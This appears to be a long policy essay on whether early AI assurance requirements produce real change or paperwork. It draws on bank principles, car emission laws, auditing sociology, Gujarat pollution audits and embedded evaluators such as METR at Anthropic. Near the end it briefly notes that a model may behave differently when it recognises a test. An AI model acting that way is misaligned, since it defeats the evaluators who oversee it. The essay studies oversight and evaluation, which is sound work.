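*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) is based on interviews with 34 people, including bankers and campaigners, and on the coding of more than 750 documents published between 2003 and 2010. In the early years the banks talked mainly about how many had joined and why membership made business sense, while campaigners talked about greenwashing and demanded that members do what they had signed up to. From about 2007 the banks increasingly took up the campaigners' subject,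 reporting on implementation and promising training and new procedures. Haack and his colleagues call this "moral entrapment", because a bank that claims a principle in public gives its critics a way to embarrass it. They expect a "creeping commitment" to follow as the bank tries to close the gap between what it claims and what it does.

The principles also brought staff who cared about them into the banks. Interviewees compared this to a Trojan horse, because the first sustainability specialists to join the banks then pushed for changes well beyond project finance. One banker recalled colleagues who had dismissed the campaigners' demand for more transparency as impossible, but later decided that they could meet it and might even gain from it. Some banks refused to join because they feared that the principles "may get out of control", which suggests that they expected the principles to have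 real effects.

Haack and colleagues conclude that easy entry was a virtue, since stricter terms might have kept membership small and left most banks outside the reach of this pressure. But their evidence concerns what banks said. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any individual bank changed its practices, and that they cannot tell whether the criticism caused the new tone. Their interviewees also knew that some banks avoided the principles by relabelling project loans as corporate finance. One campaigner said that banks resist a demand for years and then come back with something "very much watered down", perhaps a working group.

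Other research on aspirational talk is divided. Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*. A theoretical paper, *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), warns instead that a company that goes on persuading itself can create tensions that end in disengagement.

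AI vendors will feel this pressure only if somebody knows what they promised. The Equator banks made their promises in public, and in 2004 their critics founded BankTrack, a network of 36 organisations, to watch them. A vendor's answers to a security questionnaire usually go to one purchasing department, which files them. Answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry are more likely to create pressure, because a competitor, a journalist or a former employee can read them and object.

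### The cost of waiting

Delaying requirements until good methods exist leaves the people affected by AI unprotected, possibly for a long time, since the systems keep changing. Imperfect tests also find problems, such as the gap between groups that vendor C's paired CVs revealed.

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers advised that any such requirement would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Carmakers had little reason to perfect a device that nobody could make them install.

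California's first rules also came after the technology existed. Independent firms developed four devices, and the carmakers used none of them. Many of the independents then left the field because they found the state's process too unreliable to justify the investment, according to EM (2009), an air-pollution magazine.

In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars. It also set a 90% cut for nitrogen oxides. Congress did not choose a technology, and nobody was sure how carmakers would meet the limits. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that Congress might be asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

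The carmakers missed the original deadline. Congress had allowed for this by letting the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year, and five manufacturers, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, applied. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (April 1973), issued after a federal court sent the case back, granted the suspension but set interim limits. Congress postponed the full cuts in 1974 and again in 1977.

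The delays had the useful side effect of making companies that wanted more time explain in public what they had tried. To decide whether the carmakers could comply, EPA assessed the available technology and held a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* treats this process as a way of producing knowledge for regulators, carmakers, suppliers and consumer advocates.

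No 1974 model had a catalytic converter, a device that passes exhaust gas over small amounts of metals such as platinum to turn pollutants into less harmful gases. In the 1975 model year 81% of new cars had one, and by 1980 all of them did. The early converters dealt with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. The three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides, came into wide use in 1981. Its core technology was developed by firms outside the car industry, the kind of independent suppliers that had given up on California. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2022) reports that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since federal standards began in 1967, though that figure also includes the effect of many later rules.

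For the law to work, the new cars also needed unleaded fuel, because lead in petrol reduces a converter's efficiency. Carmakers also had to believe the threat of enforcement. General Motors and Ford invested heavily, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the regulators would enforce the Act, according to a summary of Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) that Hudson quotes in *Regulator credibility*.

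Gerard and Lave's *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) compares the emissions rules with another demand on the same companies, the government's 1969 airbag mandate. It argues that how a regulator implements such a policy strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. The government set a deadline of July 1973 for automatic protection of front-seat occupants, but an early and ambitious demand was not enough on its own, and the date passed without airbags becoming standard.

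### A limit and a tailpipe test

In 1970 the device needed to meet the limits did not yet exist, but the way to measure emissions did, because new cars had been subject to federal limits since the 1968 model year. To check a limit in grams per mile, a laboratory can run a car through a fixed driving cycle, collect the exhaust and weigh the pollutants. Another laboratory that follows the same procedure should get much the same result. Congress could therefore leave the engineering entirely to the industry and still know whether the industry had succeeded.

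The regulators also learned to check cars more than once. Under the system in place by 2006, a manufacturer had to submit test data before selling a car and show that the car would stay within the limits for 120,000 miles. The manufacturer and the agencies then tested cars that people had been driving. If a model failed, the agencies could order a recall at the manufacturer's expense.

Few AI requirements have either feature.

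| Requirement | Is there a limit? | Could a second tester repeat the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment by a hiring tool, tested with paired CVs | Only a rule of thumb (four fifths) | Yes, with the same CVs and the same version of the tool |
| A $100 cap on refunds by an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to prompt injection, under AIUC-1 | No | Partly, since the result depends on the tester's skill |
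| Political neutrality, under the White House memo | No | Only if both testers use the same prompts and scoring |
| Human approval of an agent's actions | No | Yes, by planting errors and counting those caught, but none of the lists requires this |
| Sound management of AI, under ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Auditors can re-examine the records, but there is no score to reproduce |

The hiring tool is the example most like the car. A legislature could publish a test set and require that no group's recommendation rate fall below nine tenths of any other's, with a deadline three years away. Vendors who cannot meet that standard today would have the same kind of problem that General Motors had in 1970. The legislature would have to pick one definition of fairness, which is a political choice that more research will not settle.

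For most of the other rows, a requirement today makes vendors produce the measurement as well as the result. The Clean Air Act is a poor precedent for that. The insurers' laboratories are a better one, because Underwriters' Laboratories and the crash-test institute developed tests that had not existed before. But fires and car crashes are common, so if certified appliances had kept catching fire, the insurers would have seen it in their claims and could have corrected the test. Insurers can hope for similar feedback on agents that issue wrong refunds, but they cannot expect it for the rarest and worst harms on the AI lists, such as help with making a biological weapon, where a test could be useless for years without a claim to reveal it.

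## The case that early requirements produce paperwork

Vendors can go on passing a useless test for years if nothing reveals that it is useless. Sceptics of early requirements expect this to be the usual result. Most of their theory comes from sociologists and accounting scholars who studied schools, hospitals and personnel departments long before AI hiring tools were sold. These scholars argued that organisations can have good reasons to keep a procedure whether or not it works.

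### Structures that outsiders expect

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) tries to explain why modern organisations have so many offices, policies and programmes, when earlier research had found that staff often broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan argue that people come to agree on what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department, and that law, professional training and public opinion reinforce the agreement. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings trust, money and a better chance of survival whether or not the structures work, while one that refuses risks looking negligent.

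But the expected structures are general and may not fit the work at hand, as when a government's standard curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in a given classroom. The school would lose standing if it dropped the curriculum, but following it to the letter would mean teaching badly. Meyer and Rowan thought such organisations would usually keep the structure and shield daily work from it. Staff use their own judgement, managers inspect little, and goals become vague. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote, adding that hospitals try to ignore data on cure rates. Close inspection would only document the gap between structure and practice. Accreditors and government agencies help to keep that gap hidden because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

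A software vendor whose customers expect an AI policy and a review committee can set up both within a month. If the committee blocked releases because of tests the engineers don't trust, the two groups would be in constant conflict, so it is easier for everyone if the committee meets once a quarter to review documents.

Early requirements can produce paperwork without anyone being dishonest. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local offices responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without being planned.

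Meyer and Rowan thought this separation was most likely where an organisation's output is hard to judge. Where customers can judge it easily, they tend to gain rights of inspection, and efficiency often decides who succeeds. On that reasoning, a promise of political neutrality should be more open to empty compliance than a $100 cap on an agent's refunds, which should be fairly safe. Their article offers a theory with examples, not measurements, and they took no position on whether the separation does harm overall. They suggested that staff who trust one another's good faith may quietly make things work.

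### Auditing the system of control

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traced this growth to political demands for accountability.

Good teaching and careful medicine are hard to inspect directly. Auditors can more easily inspect an organisation's system for controlling them, such as its written policies, minutes and records of reviews. Power argues that audits therefore shift from the work itself to the system of control, and organisations have to build systems that an auditor can check. A summary of his work written for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, links this shift to the "box-ticking" that many practitioners complain about. It also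 includes his view that, before the financial crisis, easily audited risks got more attention than difficult and complex ones.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to audit an AI system. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In an indirect verification, the vendor tests it and the auditor checks the vendor's evidence. Lam and colleagues, who work for the audit firm BABL AI, built their procedure on indirect verification, which is more efficient at scale. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them impartially, but concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

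This is a defensible choice, and financial auditors work in a similar way, but they can also confirm a company's cash balance with its bank. Auditors who check a vendor's bias tests often have no comparable outside source.

Lam and colleagues also borrow Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" for what happens when people who doubt a company turn to its auditor, then find reasons to doubt the auditor, who also needs checking. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 already has these layers of checking, with UKAS checking BSI and BSI checking the vendor.

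### When the regulated define compliance

The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating but did not clearly define discrimination. Employers therefore had to work out for themselves what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, Talking About Organizations' account of a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. They created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, which became the accepted signs of a law-abiding employer.

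Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), found that judges then adopted the employers' definition. Krieger, Best and Edelman, in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015), measured how this affected case outcomes. Trained law students coded how judges treated employers' policies and procedures in a random sample of 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. A judge "deferred" to a procedure by counting it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it was adequate.

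In one case, the employer's harassment policy told a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the employer, holding that "any reasonable policy will do".

Employees won at least something in 43% of the opinions. For each procedure a judge deferred to, the odds of such a win were about two thirds lower, which would reduce an even chance to about one in four. The reduction was only slightly larger when the judge examined the procedure and found it adequate. Judges deferred to nearly twice as many procedures as they examined and found adequate, and by the end of the century they were deferring in about a third of cases.

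Krieger and colleagues could not observe the judges' reasoning, and some judges may have decided first and cited the procedure afterwards. Two results suggest that this does not fully explain the association. It was stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more, and it held in a subset of cases where the law prohibited judges from drawing inferences against the employee.

AI law is following a similar course wherever lawmakers require vendors to manage bias without defining it. If certificates become the usual way for vendors to show they took care, a court could accept one as proof.

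The evidence from employment also gives supporters of early requirements a good reply. Edelman and others described many equal-opportunity offices as symbolic, with no real authority. But *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2017) summarises studies following a national sample of American firms over 30 years. In the average company that appointed a diversity manager, white women, Black men and women, Hispanic women and Asian American men and women each gained 7% to 18% in management over the next five years. Taskforces, which many people had expected to produce only talk, did at least as well for some groups.

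Dobbin and Kalev think these offices work because managers consider their decisions more carefully when they expect a colleague to question them. One diversity manager described the job as repeatedly asking "why this person, why not that person?" A vendor's employee who has to complete AI questionnaires could do the same with engineers, much as the first sustainability specialists did inside the Equator banks. However, only a tenth of medium and large employers had a diversity manager. Firms did not appoint them at random, and some may have done so because they already intended to change.

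### Carried out faithfully, to no known effect

Meyer and Rowan's theory is best known for explaining the gap between policy and practice, where a company doesn't follow its own rule. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential. Here the company follows the rule, but the link between the rule and its purpose is unclear.

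In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) studied strategic planning, a business practice that American charities had adopted, often because funders wanted it. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly selected charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which 93 had a plan or were writing their first. Some charities never put their plans to meaningful use. Others planned routinely, but the planning was only loosely connected to the charity's purpose. The researchers think audits often have the second problem, because companies do carry them out, but in separate departments with little connection to the main work.

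Diversity training is a better-measured example. Nearly half of medium and large American firms had it, and companies ran it in earnest. Dobbin and Kalev found that in the average company that made it mandatory for managers, Black women's share of management fell by 10% over about five years. A review of more than 900 attempts of many kinds to reduce bias found that most had weak effects and some backfired. The training's promoters, who included women executives, civil rights lawyers and liberal regulators, wanted it to work.

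Dobbin and Kalev conclude that a company can't deliberately choose a purely symbolic programme unless it knows which programmes are useless, and nobody knew. Some companies must have set up a taskforce for show and got results. Vendors are in a similar position with AI controls, so sceptics who predict that vendors will choose the least effective way to comply overestimate what vendors know.

The gap between means and ends probably fits AI assurance better than the gap between policy and practice, which an auditor can often close by asking for records. As audits spread, fewer vendors should skip their tests, but those that faithfully run uninformative tests will keep passing. Where good methods don't yet exist, even a sincere vendor can't choose the right one.

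### Trying the claim on one question

The earlier form asked, "Do you test your AI system for biased or harmful output?" Vendor B ran a public set of questions about stereotypes on the model underneath its hiring tool. Suppose B repeats this test before each of twelve releases, and its score rises from 71 to 88 out of 100. An auditor asks for the twelve reports and gets them, so B's practice matches its policy.

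Applicants may not be treated any more fairly. The tool might mark people down for career breaks because of B's own instructions to the model, which the stereotype test didn't cover. A score of 88 could mean no gap between groups or a gap of ten percentage points, and neither the buyer nor B can tell which from the reports.

A researcher could check whether the public test predicts how equally hiring tools treat applicants. She could take thirty tools, run the public test on the model beneath each one, and run paired CVs like vendor C's through the tools themselves. If the tools with better scores also treated the pairs more equally, it would make sense for the form to require the public test. If there were no relationship, the buyer would have learned nothing about hiring from twelve careful reports.

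The claim does not hold for every requirement. For the control specification "Implement model integrity checks", the only real doubt is whether and how often the vendor runs the checks, because engineers understand well why comparing fingerprints detects tampering. The gap between doing what is required and achieving its purpose is a much bigger problem for bias, prompt injection and neutrality, where the tests are weakest, than for ordinary software security.

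Supporters of early requirements can add that a faithful practice at least leaves data behind. B's twelve scores would be useful to the researcher if B let her see them, whereas a vendor that invented its answers would have nothing to give her.

### What the paperwork might cost

If useless paperwork were free, early requirements would do little harm. Sceptics allege at least four costs, and the evidence for them is uneven.

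The first possible harm is false confidence. Krieger and colleagues cite experiments in which Cheryl Kaiser and her collaborators gave people descriptions of hypothetical organisations. When a description included diversity programmes, white and male participants judged the organisation fairer to women and minorities, even when other facts indicated that it had disadvantaged those groups. Researchers could test AI certificates in the same way, by showing purchasing officers the facts about a hiring tool, including an unexplained gap between groups, and adding a certificate to half of the files. If the officers who saw the certificate rated the tool as fairer, or skipped a test of their own, that would show that certificates can create false confidence.

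A vendor that engages in audit-washing exploits such confidence. Lam and colleagues see plenty of room for this, since most AI auditing efforts publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because clients require confidentiality. Lawmakers have also given little guidance on auditors' qualifications or quality control, so two audits under one law can differ greatly, and an auditor may face liability for assurance that turns out to be false. Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which trained and accredited auditors judge a system against public criteria, reach a definite result, and publish at least the main findings.

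Publication would make the crudest audit-washing harder because buyers could read the audit's scope, but it would not help much if the criteria were weak. Lam and colleagues deliberately keep the audit narrow, judging compliance with a particular law or standard so that results are comparable. A tool could legitimately pass a poor standard, and its vendor could show the result to a customer or judge who takes "passed" to mean "fair". The judges Edelman studied made much the same mistake without any auditor misleading them. A second assessor could measure the problem by checking a sample of approved systems for the harms that buyers believe the audit covered. If few failed, the worry about audit-washing would be overblown.

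A second alleged harm is that safety staff spend their time on forms. Bromley and Powell list diverting resources from core goals among the main consequences of monitoring work whose link to results is unclear. If a vendor receives 60 questionnaires a year and each takes an engineer six hours, they take up 360 hours, about a fifth of a working year. That matters far more to a company with one safety engineer than to a company with fifty.

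The hours an engineer spends on forms would not by themselves prove harm, because the engineer might otherwise have worked on new features. Good evidence would be a vendor's time records from before and after it started receiving the forms, and counts of the tests its staff ran and the faults they fixed. People who expect questionnaires to give assurance work a budget and an owner would predict that staff fixed more faults. If they did, the hours were well spent.

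Assurance requirements may also shut out small vendors, because the cost of assurance does not shrink with the company. If a certificate cost $40,000 a year, a vendor with $500,000 in revenue would spend 8% of its revenue on it, and one with $100 million would spend 0.04%. Respondents to the British government's consultation expected this problem but did not measure it. One could test for it by comparing the number and size of bidders before and after a public buyer adopts a requirement, alongside similar buyers that did not adopt one.

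If the number of small bidders fell, the researcher would still have to check whether the firms that left had worse products than those that stayed, because a buyer might be glad to lose vendors that could not protect applicants' data. Requirements can also increase the number of small bidders if certificates and insurance help small vendors win large customers, as AIUC's founders hope.

Sceptics also worry that weak early methods become fixed in place, and the evidence from employment is strongest on this point. Diversity training stayed popular despite hundreds of studies finding that bias is hard to reduce through training, and lawyers helped to entrench it. When American employers settled large discrimination suits and agreed to change their programmes, 87% of the settlements included equal-opportunity training and 86% a posted policy, according to figures that Dobbin and Kalev cite.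 None of the measures that regularly appeared in these settlements increased workforce diversity, and mentoring, which did increase it, was not regularly included.

Bromley and Powell make a slightly different prediction, that organisations in this position go through perpetual reform. AI questionnaires may fit that prediction better than the first. Their publishers revise them often, and the Cloud Security Alliance replaced the first version of its matrix within about a year. A vendor could spend a decade moving from one untested method to the next. Counting the items that a publisher removed between editions because research had found that they did not work would help distinguish progress from repeated revision.

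## The case that it depends on the test and the tester

Others accept much of both arguments but think that some early requirements will work. They expect a demand for assurance to change what vendors do if somebody can check the vendor's claim and the checker has nothing to gain from a pass. If either condition is missing, they expect the paperwork that sceptics describe.

The best evidence for this view comes from pollution audits in India. Everyone there could agree on how to measure pollution, and a randomised trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

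### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced the country's first third-party environmental audits. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay an audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed degrees in engineering, chemistry or biology, and teams had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

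Plants, auditors and regulators nevertheless considered the reports unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites accounts that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. It estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review.

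With the board's cooperation, the researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the audit system for a randomly chosen half:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck" but not which visits the colleges would repeat.
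- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges measured a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare the true readings with the reported ones.

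When plants hired their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. When the researchers assigned the auditor, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under the two systems, so the reform did not simply attract more honest firms.

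The plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found an average drop of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the board saved its harshest penalties for them, which could include cutting off their electricity.

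This is better evidence than anything on the Equator banks or the Bay Area charities, because the researchers assigned the reform at random and traced its effects through to pollution. It cannot show which of the four changes mattered, since the researchers introduced them together, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. An auditor assigned at random would still skip the sampling if the fee did not cover it, and an auditor the plant could replace would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

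The reform also cost more, with a flat fee nearly twice the 24,000 rupees that the other plants reported paying on average. The central fund held money raised for the study, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or a public budget. About three plants in ten in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform did not change that. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

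### Repeating a measurement on a hiring tool

A group of public buyers could copy the design for vendor C's hiring tool by collecting a fee from each vendor, drawing an assessor by lot, and paying a second laboratory to repeat one audit in five with new paired CVs. An assessor who faked all of 15 audits would have a 3.5% chance (0.8 to the power of 15) of escaping every check.

Whether a check exposes the fake depends on how precisely the laboratory can repeat the test. Suppose the tool really recommends one group 4 percentage points less often, and the laboratory runs 500 pairs. With as many split decisions as in C's own test, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points either way. That would expose an assessor who had reported no gap, but not one who had reported a gap of 2 points. With 2,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points, and a reported gap of 2 points would look doubtful too.

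The method stops working sooner for prompt injection and political neutrality. Two honest testers can get different results on these, so it would be unfair to dock an assessor's pay whenever the laboratory disagreed.

Repeating the measurements would not make vendor B's stereotype test informative, because an honest laboratory would get the same 88 again. In Gujarat, any accurate reading was useful because the auditors were measuring the pollution that the law limited. The Gujarat trial therefore supports the conditional view's claim about testers but assumes its claim about tests.

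### Training the assessors first

In Britain neither the tests nor the testers were ready, and the 2025 roadmap was an attempt to decide what to build first. According to the roadmap, the British AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 employees, and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thought this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down, which would mean growth of about 30% a year. The roadmap also cites a government analysis from November 2024 that counted 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the size of the market depends heavily on which firms are included. Independent assessors are a relatively small part of it on any count.

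The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. An outside body could certify or register individual assessors who show they have the right skills, certify the processes assessors use, such as a procedure for bias audits, or accredit whole firms as competent.

There were other objections to certifying processes besides the risk of suggesting a false consensus. Certification is slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Certification is also static, so an assessor who found a better method would have trouble switching to it. And assessors combine processes differently for each client, which makes it hard to say what a certificate for one process covers.

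Assurance firms were hard to accredit because their services varied too much for one set of requirements to suit them all, and there were few standards to accredit them against. The most feasible route was to accredit the bodies that certify management systems, and UKAS was then piloting this for ISO/IEC 42001.

The remaining option was to certify the people who carry out assurance. The government expected professional certification to help firms show that their staff were competent, give customers more confidence and offer newcomers a route into the field. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for security workers, offered a model, and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. Another possible argument is that a trained person can drop a method when a better one appears. Still, the government thought it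 was too early for a regulated profession. Some certificates for individuals existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Assessors were mostly training their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

The consortium that began work in June 2026 is meant to lay the groundwork by producing a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from the companies they examine. The map may turn out to be the most useful of the three. Companies withhold material for commercial reasons, and some fear handing over too much because nobody has told them how much is normal. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, and has no date.

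Gujarat is an awkward precedent for this plan. Its auditors had degrees and certificates, and they risked losing the certificates, but almost three in ten of their audits still contained a false pass. Training helps assessors who don't know how to do the work, but Gujarat's auditors had an incentive to do it badly. The British government set out to remove barriers in quality, skills, access to information and innovation, but its list leaves out assessors' dependence on the companies that pay them. A code of ethics could address that dependence, but a voluntary code would be weaker than the rules that failed in Gujarat.

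The government could reply that competent people have to come first, because without them nobody can do the repeat measurements either. Duflo and colleagues were able to send in engineering colleges that already had long experience sampling pollution.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stages for the developers of the most capable models. Outside auditors would use the companies' unpublished information to verify their claims about safety and security, and would label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels.

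At the lower levels an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they equate with current best practice, as a baseline for every developer whose models are no more than a year behind the leaders. They suggest the second as a near-term goal for the leaders. They call for research and pilots to make the third and fourth feasible, as neither is yet technically or organisationally possible.

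A label of this kind would have told buyers how much the assessor had taken on trust, which the "yes" on the security questionnaire did not. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing now and to ask for more as the methods improve. Under their proposal, findings would include the conditions under which they hold and would expire when those conditions change.

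To protect auditors' independence, they would have auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. They say that ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company should be "urgently explored". They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to decide who may audit listed American companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The AI version would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

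Such a body could do part of the work that the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But the American reform left listed companies paying their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that. Gujarat's rules did set a three-year maximum, and it was not enough. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which would gain from a larger market.

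*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project, sets out a procedure for assessing ordinary AI systems. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people who use the system, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the system's life on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. Vendor C, with its careful tests and unequal results, could score well on process and badly on outcome. The final report gives one of four verdicts, including that the organisation did not give enough access for an evaluation, so the report shows when a vendor has withheld the records needed.

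The researchers tried the procedure on a company's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four employees, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven people. They also presented it to six experts. They concluded that it was usable in both settings and good at finding problems specific to each system. This evidence is encouraging but limited, as they acknowledge. Members of the team that designed the procedure also applied it, and they recruited the experts partly through their own contacts. They note that properly testing whether it improves AI systems would take a randomised study over several years. Even so, by their count, about two thirds of existing tools for responsible AI come with no evidence of usefulness.

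Much of the grading depends on judgement. For example, a system that fits "some" of an organisation's existing practices earns a lower grade than one that fits "most" of them. A useful next trial would have two teams grade the same system without conferring, then compare their grades.

An organisation could also go through the procedure for show. The document-tagging tool was already out of service when the researchers assessed it. That was fine for a pilot, but a vendor could time a real assessment just as late, or advertise its grades for process and omit its grades for outcome. A rule that sets the timing and requires the whole report to be published would make both harder.

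### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while a company is using it internally, many risks depend on the company's own procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Gujarat's plants could also behave differently when tested, since they knew the dates of the audit visits and could run their filters on those days. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a final test could not have caught the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

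In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the following month that a team from METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI models, had started work on those terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports the details. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may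 say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR is funded by donations. It refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies and has taken no money from the companies themselves, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership with a consulting firm in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

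| | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat in the trial | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The plant | Researchers, by lot | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Who repeats the work? | Nobody | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | No one has to | No one has to |

METR's first reports after the announcement are some evidence that an assessor on these terms can disagree with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's account of the danger that AI could take over AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

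METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits. For that assessment Anthropic could redact anything not already public, whereas its October announcement limited redactions to narrow categories. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list much of what was missing. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence it had, but they can't check the conclusions against the evidence.

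Close access also did not settle what the evidence meant. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Access lets an honest assessor see more, but it does not provide a test with a clear result.

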